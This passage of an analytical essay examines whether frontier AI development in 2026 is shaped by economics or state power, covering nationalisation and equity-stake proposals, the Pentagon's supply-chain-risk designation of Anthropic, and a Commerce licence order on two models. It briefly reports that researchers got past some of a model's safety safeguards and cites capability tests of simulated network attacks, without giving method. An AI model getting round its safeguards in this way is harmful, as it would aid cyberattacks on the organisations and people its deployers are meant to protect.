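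If the political account is right, the leading American companies should merge or come under state control as their models gain military value, even if each could still cover its own costs. If the economic account is right, they should stay separate for as long as each can raise capital. A merger that the government forced on companies with plenty of willing investors would therefore be strong evidence for the political account, whereas a merger of laboratories that had run out of money would be an ordinary consolidation, even if military officials were involved.

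Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, and parts of his argument have held up well. AI does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, and the government now takes an interest in their releases and uses their models for military purposes. But the companies remain separate and private. Altman had written to Musk about a "Manhattan Project for AI" in 2015. In March 2026 he said that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, but that this didn't seem very likely "on the current trajectory", as Futurism reports. Alex Karp, who runs the military software company Palantir, had been warning other technology chiefs for six months that the government would nationalise them, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*.

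### One Western project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a late 2024 paper by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, examines whether such a merger would be a good idea. The main attraction of a merger is that Western laboratories would stop racing each other and so have less reason to neglect safety. The government could also help a single project protect its secrets. But China might respond by speeding up its own project and trying harder to steal from the American one, so Hadshar and Davidson could not tell whether the race with China or the security of the models would get better or worse.

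Hadshar and Davidson were more confident about how centralising would affect power. When several laboratories compete, customers have alternatives and it is harder for any one laboratory to dominate. A single project would have no domestic rival, and the few people in charge of it might gain control over everyone else. For this reason, their best guess was that centralising would do more harm than good, though they called it very uncertain. The same fear of a single controller divided OpenAI's founders, but in a centralised project that controller would probably be a president.

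They also rejected the view that a single project is inevitable. Rising training costs favour fewer developers, but not necessarily just one. Governments can also impose security rules on several companies at once, as they do with competing arms manufacturers.

Merging the five leading American developers would bring together only as much compute as OpenAI would have by itself in about 14 months at its current rate of growth. At the end of 2025 the five were together using about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone, and OpenAI's spending on compute grows about threefold a year. A 14-month lead over everyone else would still be valuable, but the project could get all of it only by cutting off the five companies' customers, whose payments help cover the cost of the chips.

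Merging the American frontier developers under state ownership would reduce their number from about five to one. The effect on concentration in the rest of the world is less clear. Customers abroad would face a monopoly owned by a foreign state, and some of their governments would probably pay much more than they do now for an alternative.

### Five per cent or fifty

The ownership proposals that reached Washington in 2026 were much less ambitious than Aschenbrenner's project, and most had little to do with defence. In early June, NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* reported that officials had held preliminary talks with large AI companies about acquiring shares in them. Altman had first suggested the idea to Trump in early 2025. The companies would hand over the shares voluntarily, and the returns might pay for a dividend to every American household. Anthropic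 was not in such talks, according to a person familiar with them.

In July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was discussing giving the Trump administration a 5% stake. The stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation, according to Ziady (2026), in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*. OpenAI suggested that the other leading American developers give up the same share. The stock would go into a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil wealth. Congress might have to approve the plan.

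OpenAI presumably expects something in return for offering the government a $42.6 billion stake for free. Kalash calls a small public stake "political insurance" because it may cost less than strict regulation, an antitrust case or a forced break-up. It could also protect against bankruptcy. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested government rescue funds in late 2025 but quickly withdrew the suggestion, and Altman said that the market should deal with the company if its bets went wrong. Yet OpenAI had written to the White House to ask for grants, loans and loan guarantees to expand industrial capacity, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*.

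The government's motive looks mostly financial. Trump pointed to the profit on Intel, and Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that even a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. A popular dividend might also make voters like AI more. By the standard used so far, a stake counts as economic if a government would want it for the income alone. Such a stake could still increase concentration, because a government that owns part of the leading companies loses money if it breaks them up or lets them fail, and gains nothing from a newcomer that takes their customers.

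Senator Bernie Sanders sought control as well as income in the bill he introduced on 18 June, which would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A seven-member commission would use the shares' votes to block decisions that hurt the public, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Paying out 5% of a $7 trillion fund each year would give every American just over $1,000. But the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies make no profit, as Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports.

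The bill could change the number of producers in two ways. First, it would make companies separate their AI businesses from the rest, so Google's and Meta's laboratories would lose their advertising revenue and need their own investors. Google's could probably find them, but Meta's might not. Second, the tax would apply to any AI company with annual sales above $200 million. If that included companies that passed the threshold later, a newcomer's investors would pay the whole fixed cost of entry but keep only half of the earnings. In the entry formula's invented example, a newcomer would then need to expect earnings of 40 instead of 20.

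Adam Thierer opposes all of these plans in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He calls outright government ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft" nationalisation, and argues that both rest on the belief that AI is too important to leave to competition. He sees markets as a way to find out which ideas work. He argues that officials who own part of the industry would have to decide which companies to support and which technical approaches to pursue, so fewer new firms would get the chance to prove those officials wrong. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

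Thierer's argument is strong against Sanders's commission, which could veto business decisions, but weaker against a 5% non-voting stake, where the danger is favouritism more than central planning. To guard against favouritism, Kalash proposes putting the shares in a separate fund with no say in running the companies and guaranteeing that the companies get no protection from antitrust law or insolvency. A president might not respect that guarantee if a company worth a trillion dollars were about to fail.

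Partial government ownership could help foreign competitors. Buntz reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, wrote on LinkedIn that nobody would trust an AI company partly owned by the American government, and compared this to American distrust of Huawei. Marcus thought the French company Mistral would benefit.

In October 2026 the Canadian government agreed to invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, a Toronto developer that one of its ministers had promised to make "a Canadian champion" (BetaKit, *Cohere deal won't be last time feds take stake in Canadian tech*). Canada is paying to keep a domestic producer competitive. In the American talks, by contrast, companies that didn't need the state's money were offering it shares.

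### The position in December 2026

None of the American proposals had been carried out by early December 2026. Trump told *TIME* in late September that he would not nationalise the frontier laboratories. When asked why the government didn't take shares in them as it had in Intel, he said "I might", according to Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Sanders's bill never had much chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. People outside government continued to call for full nationalisation, including the journalist Ackerman (2026), who compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*.

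Kalash argues that nationalisation has already begun, because it usually starts with subsidies, government purchases, export controls and small ownership stakes. If all of these count, almost every government is nationalising its AI industry, and no evidence could disprove the prediction of state control. Restrictions on sales are evidence of political motives, but they affect who may use the models and haven't reduced the number of companies that make them.

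The economic account has done better on that number so far. The models have become far more capable since 2024, and the leading companies have stayed separate while investors compete to fund them. Anthropic's share sales in November 2026 raised more than it has to pay within a year for all its compute and infrastructure commitments. OpenAI was seeking new money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

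AI companies may find it harder to raise money. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that by the day Anthropic listed, the Nasdaq had fallen more than 11% since early October, and some investors had cut their estimates of Anthropic's value from $2 trillion to as little as $1.1 trillion. If a leading laboratory ran out of money, the government's choice of buyer would be better evidence of its motives than the sale itself. It would let a Saudi or Japanese fund buy the laboratory if it wanted only the best price, but if it cared more about security, it would insist on an American buyer who paid less or take over the laboratory itself.

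## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The American government owns no part of Anthropic, but in early 2026 it tried to force the company to accept the military's terms. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon turned to the company's rivals instead. The dispute therefore helps show how much military demand determines which companies develop the most advanced AI.

### The contract and the two refusals

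In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes from logistics to "warfighting". Anthropic's Claude models were for a time the only ones on the Pentagon's classified network, according to Valinsky (2026), in *Pentagon strikes deals with 8 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic*.

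That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

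The Pentagon objected to a private company setting limits on lawful operations. Thayer (2026) defends this view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a military that depends on a supplier's AI cannot plan properly if the supplier keeps control over some lawful uses.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused two days later. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designations followed in early March. The Pentagon had never before labelled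 an American company a supply chain risk, according to *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026).

### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court (D.C. Circuit) |
| Law | Section 3252, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 2018 |
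| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin held that the older law covers covert sabotage, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. Nobody disputed that Anthropic cannot change or switch off a model once it is on military systems. Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising the government, and had given it no chance to respond first. She added that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from someone else. The government's own behaviour weakened its case. The risk assessment came from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who was also negotiating with Anthropic. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

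The law at issue in Washington is broader. It covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks is manipulation, whatever the motive (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat" (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

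The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude off its systems and stop contractors from using it in their defence work. The Washington ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, and the court had not yet decided (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). On 20 November Michael said that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

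The two courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon acted to make an example of a critic, as Lin thought, or to have control over its own weapons and software, as the appeals court thought. Neither motive is commercial. The Pentagon also gave up a product that many of its people preferred. Staff and contractors told Reuters that Claude was better than the alternatives, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*.

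### What the contract was worth

The table compares the July 2025 contracts with the $17.0 billion of revenue that Nolan reports for Anthropic's third quarter of 2026.

| | Maximum value | Share of one quarter's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's contract, whole two years | $200 million | 1.2% |
| Anthropic's contract, average per quarter | $25 million | 0.15% |
| All four companies' contracts together | $800 million | 4.7% |

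In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned the full value of its Pentagon contract about every 26 hours. The contract mattered more when Anthropic signed it, since $100 million a year would have been about 4% of revenue at the company's rate of sales in the first half of 2025. Even then, losing it would hardly have stopped Anthropic from training its next model, so military income cannot explain the company's scale.

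Anthropic stood to lose much more if other customers left for fear of the Pentagon. It told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", mostly through defence contractors and other firms that work for the government. If its fourth-quarter revenue only matched its third, Anthropic would take in about $50 billion in 2026, and a loss of $3 billion would be 6% of that. Anthropic was seeking the court's help, so its estimate may be high, but it implies that the government could threaten at least ten times as much revenue as it was paying the company.

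### Who gained the classified work

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In May 2026 the Pentagon agreed with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks: SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, Oracle and the start-up Reflection AI. Michael told Vincent and other reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work off Claude by September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that military users liked the newer ChatGPT models better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Michael had written the risk assessment used to justify the change, so he was not a neutral judge.

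Anthropic seems to have kept its place at the frontier despite the dispute. Its revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the designation and rose by almost half in the next. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express. Parts of the government also still wanted its best work. Lin cited news reports that in about April the National Security Agency started using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws.

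Anthropic's success is only a partial test, though, because Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, four weeks after Hegseth announced them. The appeals court left the narrower exclusion in place. Anthropic has shown that a laboratory can lead without military customers, but not that it could still lead if every military supplier had to avoid it.

The new Pentagon work also did not bring the other companies to the frontier. OpenAI, Google and xAI were already there, and Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle mostly sell the computing power and chips that frontier developers use. Reflection AI is the only newcomer that military demand might help. It had raised $2 billion in October 2025, before its agreement with the Pentagon, and its backers include a fund in which Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. Political connections may therefore have helped it, but there is no public evidence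 that they did.

### Horowitz on how military innovations spread

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz offers a reason why the military is such a small customer. He argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much a military must reorganise to use it. To use aircraft carriers, a navy had to buy the ships and planes, then rebuild its training, tactics and careers around them, so few countries ever did it well. Suicide bombing is cheap, but Horowitz found that older armed groups with settled methods, such as the Provisional IRA, tended not to adopt it.

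In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz applied the theory to AI, which he considered more like electricity or the combustion engine than a weapon. If civilian companies developed most of it, many militaries could adopt it, and the first to do so would not stay ahead for long. Rich states would keep their advantage longer if the important military uses needed special systems with no civilian market.

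So far, events have been closer to the first case. Civilian customers pay for training the models, and the Pentagon gets a version of the result for a tiny part of the cost. The organisational side has been harder. Clearing a new AI supplier for secret and top-secret networks used to take 18 months or longer, and suppliers told Reuters that it now takes less than three months. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems, which did not let staff build AI agents.

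Horowitz's theory is less accurate about who can get the technology. In 2018 he could reasonably expect a civilian product to spread widely, but the best models of 2026 run on machines that a few American companies control, and those companies or their government can deny a foreign army access. Open-weight models come closer to what he expected, since any military with enough chips can run one that is a few months behind the best. His theory explains which militaries can use an innovation, but not how many companies can afford to build it.

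### Law, secrecy and future contracts

A government can change what a company does through its legal powers, secret work and the prospect of later contracts, even if it has paid the company very little. Revenue may therefore be the wrong measure of military influence.

The legal powers are the strongest part of this reply. Hegseth's order of 27 February barred every military supplier from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Anthropic rents nearly all its chips, and two of its main providers, Amazon and Google, also supply the Pentagon. Taken literally, the order would have made them choose between the military and Anthropic. If they had chosen the military, Anthropic would have lost most of its computing power, however many customers it had. The government's lawyers later conceded that no law allowed such a ban, but more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts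 about working with it, and one partner replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

Secrecy makes military income harder to measure. Biddle obtained the 2025 contracts only by suing, and the government had blacked out much of the text. The Pentagon didn't answer Noury's question about the financial terms of the May agreements, so military revenue may now be well above the figures in the table. But that revenue would have to be very large to change the argument. The Pentagon would have had to pay Anthropic $1.7 billion in three months to supply even a tenth of the company's third-quarter revenue.

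Companies may also accept terms now in the hope of winning larger contracts later. Valinsky notes that Congress set aside a large sum in 2025 for the Pentagon to spend on AI and offensive cyber operations. The eight companies that signed in May agreed to "lawful operational use", and the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). After seeing what happened to Anthropic, a laboratory would probably be more reluctant to refuse.

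This reply is right about how laboratories behave and which military tasks their models will perform. It is less convincing about the number of laboratories, because the only measure that could have eliminated one had no legal basis and lasted four weeks.

### Wanting to use AI and wanting to concentrate it

The Pentagon clearly wanted to use Claude in war, and reportedly did so against Iran even after the talks collapsed. That is a military motive, but not a motive to keep AI in few hands. A government with the second motive would ask for exclusive rights to a model, or stop its developer from selling it to others. Hegseth demanded Claude without limits and, as far as the court record shows, did not object to Anthropic selling it to everyone else. (The Commerce Department's action against two of Anthropic's models in June was a separate matter.)

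As a buyer, the Pentagon has good reason to want more producers. Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, because the leading company changes so often. Faster clearance also helps newcomers compete for classified work. The preference for several suppliers does not extend to Chinese ones. *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* (Howard and Lerman, 2026) reports that the government has also used supply chain powers to restrict DeepSeek. Such restrictions favour American suppliers as a group without choosing among them.

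Military demand could matter more if the Pentagon came to need models that no civilian customer would pay for, which is the second of Horowitz's two cases. The defence budget would then have to cover the developer's fixed costs, and the Pentagon would decide how many companies could afford to build such models.

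## The 2026 order restricting Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic was already restricting who could use its best models two months before the American government did. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and said it had no plans to offer the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, that would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access.

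OpenAI and Google could keep training their own models regardless of who had access to Mythos, so the case is better evidence about who may use advanced AI than about who can build it.

### Safety, liability or profit?

Anthropic gave safety as its reason. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, and Anthropic wanted companies to fix them before attackers had similar tools. It hoped to sell such models widely once it had safeguards to block the most dangerous answers.

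Liability may have mattered too, though the announcement doesn't mention it. If criminals used a public version of Mythos to break into a bank, the bank might sue, and Anthropic could hardly claim it hadn't known of the risk. But a company might vet its customers because it fears lawsuits or because it fears the harm itself, so we can't tell from the limited release how much each fear mattered.

Woodward and Rogoyski suspect a commercial motive. They see warnings about dangerous models as part of the publicity laboratories use to raise money for training. A model that is too dangerous to sell is good advertising. The release was also cheap for Anthropic, which promised $100 million of free use, less than 1% of its second-quarter revenue. When chips are scarce, a model with few users takes little capacity away from other customers.

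Anthropic's next release helps separate these motives. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for its Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic, they are the same underlying model at the same price, but Fable 5 passes most questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model. Mythos 5 drops some of these safeguards. Since the two presumably cost about the same to run, a shortage of chips doesn't explain why most customers could buy only Fable. Publicity is a weak explanation too, because the restriction lasted long after the first headlines. Only a small set of vetted organisations had access to the later Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Safety, perhaps with some fear of lawsuits, explains the restriction better.

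The economic account does explain how Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public. The company planned to remove the model from its subscriptions after two weeks and charge for each use instead. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes that plan to worries about computing capacity. In July Anthropic permanently restored Fable 5 to its more expensive subscriptions, which Willison attributes to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and perhaps from Moonshot's Kimi K3. One of Fable's safeguards also protects Anthropic's business by detecting attempts at distillation and passing those requests to the older model, which makes it harder for rivals to copy Fable's abilities.

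Anthropic eventually gave institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, access to Mythos, according to Fortune (2026). In early June, after weeks of negotiations, it offered access to the European Union. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the EU lost access within days because of the American order.

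### Eighteen days under a licence

At 5.21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in the United States or abroad. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available.

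| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Some American organisations |
| 1 July | The public | Some American organisations, with talks on adding others |

The government worried that people could bypass Fable's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and cloud suppliers, had found a way past some of the safeguards. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, said officials first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the problem narrow and the order a misunderstanding. The company later reported that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7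 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same software flaws. If so, the order denied foreigners very little that they couldn't get from Moonshot.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. But others also had reason to doubt that security was the government's only motive, because the Pentagon was still fighting the company in court. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that Defense Secretary Hegseth celebrated the order and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict similar models from other companies. Within two weeks, however, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners. OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July. Punishing Anthropic was therefore not the government's only aim, although it gave Anthropic a legal order and only made a request of OpenAI.

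On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the whole order four days later. In exchange, Anthropic promised to search for security risks and deal with those it found, to tell officials about malicious use, and to help write standards for later models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that it said stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests, which makes the product slightly less useful than it was before the order.

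### Is an answer an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it notify a single company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect at once, while a new rule usually has to wait for public comment. Commerce had used these letters before to stop sales of AI chips to China, but it had never used export controls to restrict the use of a particular AI model. The Trump administration had also never enforced the 2025 threshold for model weights. Just Security calls the breadth of the order unprecedented, because these letters usually concern particular trading partners that the government suspects of helping weapons programmes.

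Under the export rules, a company exports technology when it sends it abroad, and makes a "deemed export" when it releases technology to a foreign national inside the United States. It is far from clear that Anthropic does either when it answers a question. A customer in Tokyo who sends a prompt receives a reply, but not the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. Commerce's old advice on rented computing capacity supports this reading. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked that power.

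Commerce could point out that a foreign laboratory can distil the model by collecting enough answers, so access may give away much of the technology. It could also argue that some answers might themselves count as controlled technology, if somebody needs them to build a tool for cyberattacks. But the letter required a licence for the models as a whole, not for particular answers. It also cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, and that rule is an odd basis for cutting off a Japanese bank. The government had a stronger case for restricting Anthropic's own foreign staff, because some of them work directly with the weights.

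Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government withdrew it. The November rule on rented computing power largely avoids the same legal problem because it requires a licence for chips, which are clearly goods.

### Voluntary reviews and a voluntary accord

The June order restricting the two models was out of line with the government's stated policy. In May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements to let the government test their models, according to *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026). Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), set up a similar voluntary process for all developers. The head of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models have strong enough cyber abilities to be covered.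 The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and the government and developer choose those partners together.

According to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the draft that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks opposed had allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the shorter period a minor win for the industry, because the rest of the text had hardly changed and companies still feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory.

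The executive order expressly rules out using the new process to create compulsory licences for AI models, but ten days later the Commerce Department demanded a licence under a different law. Any developer thinking about skipping the voluntary review now knows that the government can do this instead. In July, Google gave officials early access to a model for cybersecurity, and Anthropic promised them computing power for their tests and earlier access to its own models.

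The details of the review were due by 1 August. Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials went through a draft with Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others on 4 August, but that the White House planned to show it only to companies that might take part. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Because the framework is secret, foreign customers also cannot tell whether their nationality will count against them when officials help choose who gets a model first.

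On 29 September, Musk, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump at the White House. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed that companies should monitor their frontier models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor and put a board committee in charge of fixing problems. The accord has no legal force, though Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding".

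*Incumbent Advantage*, an AI Central commentary critical of the laboratories, argues that the signatories already did most of this and would gain if Congress made it law. Sacks made a similar argument about Amodei's plan. Congress hasn't passed such a law, and none of the four measures concerns who may use a model.

### Will states lock AI down?

In his August 2026 essay *Locked Down*, AI policy writer Anton Leicht treats episodes like the June order as the start of something permanent. He argues that states have always taken control of technologies that threaten their monopoly on violence, and that AI now gives private companies, and will eventually give their customers, the means to do serious damage. Companies can only say that their safeguards will probably hold for a while, and he argues that no intelligence official will accept that for long.

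Leicht also thinks a lockdown could last. Frontier AI depends on huge data centres, nervous investors and the government's goodwill, which make it easier to control than a printing press. A state with the best AI could use it to watch for competing projects and monitor how chips are made and used. At first the state needs no new law, because companies go along with official requests, partly from fear of something worse and partly from alarm at their own products. Leicht argues for "optimistic fatalism", the view that the state will take control anyway, so reformers should try to divide that control between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between government and outside bodies.

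The informal stage looks much as Leicht describes it. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 on request, and the promises Anthropic made to get its models back outlasted the order. But access has widened since June. In October Anthropic opened a three-level access programme that security teams can apply to. A newer version of Fable is on general sale for 20% less than its predecessor, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. On the day of the White House accord, Trump said he would "never stifle the growth" of AI and promised not to limit its development, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

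Leicht gives no date, so a few months can't refute the forecast. Funding is a harder problem for it, because Leicht accepts that the government needs the laboratories to stay in business, and they pay for training partly with revenue from foreign customers. A government that locked down frontier AI completely would have to replace that revenue or accept slower progress. Rozenshtein thought officials wanted a quick end to the June dispute because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American industry. For now, officials seem content to lock down a few dangerous abilities and let companies sell the rest.

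### Do bans send customers to China?

Critics' more immediate worry was that the order would help Chinese AI developers. Lawfare reports that the Chinese laboratory Zhipu released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after Anthropic's shutdown, advertising access without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* reports that Microsoft and other companies were considering how to offer Chinese models on their platforms. Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress called it "a gift to China" to ban Fable while selling China chips. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, points out that the same government wanted the world to build on American AI.

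The argument makes sense, because a customer who has downloaded a model's weights no longer has to worry that a US government order will cut off access. But the early examples are weak evidence. Training a model takes a long time, so Zhipu and Rio must have started long before the order, which at most gave them a good moment to publish. Chinese open models were also gaining users before June, mainly because they were cheap. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the quarter after the order, so any customers who left were too few to stop its growth. Some customers may have added a Chinese model as a backup, which wouldn't show up in Anthropic's accounts.

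Chinese models could not yet fully replace American ones for the work that worried the government. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British and American assessment of Kimi K3 from July 2026, which included a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the strongest completed it six or seven times in ten. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary Fable customer wouldn't get that performance. A foreign bank that lost Mythos in June therefore couldn't download an equivalent, but a software company that lost Fable could find a replacement only a few months behind.

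### Nationality without alliances

The order clearly meets the first of the five tests. The government barred foreigners but not citizens, and the first customers to get Mythos back were all American. The timing also supports the political account, because neither costs nor demand had changed in the three days since the launch. Even if officials partly wanted to punish Anthropic, that motive wasn't commercial either. Without the government's decision, customers worldwide would have kept their access.

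However, the order treated allies and rivals alike. Anthropic could serve neither a Japanese hospital nor a Chinese ministry, and governments discussed a scheme for trusted partners, at the G7, only after allies had reason to worry. The political account predicts that states will treat allies better than rivals. The June order fits a cruder version of that account, in which officials in a hurry protect their own country first.

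The order removed no producer, and it lasted only 18 days, which was too short for a new one to emerge. A permanent ban could increase the number of producers. In the entry formula's invented example, customers spend 200, which supports three firms. Suppose half of that spending comes from abroad. If American companies could no longer sell to foreigners, their market would shrink to 100 and support only two firms. The other 100 could support two foreign firms, if they could get the chips and researchers, and the world would then have four producers.

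## Nuclear weapons, airliners, satellite navigation and encryption

The order on Fable 5 did not last long enough to show what a lasting ban would do. For older technologies, the outcomes are known after decades. Governments tried to keep nuclear weapons and strong encryption in few hands, but largely succeeded only with nuclear weapons. They also paid for airliners and navigation satellites that private investors would not have funded, partly because they didn't want to depend on the United States.

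### Thirty-one countries with the means, nine with the bomb

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share, usually to 3–5% for power reactors and over 90% for weapons, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. Reprocessing plants separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. According to Carlson (2022), the difficulty of developing enrichment or reprocessing is still a major obstacle to the spread of nuclear weapons.

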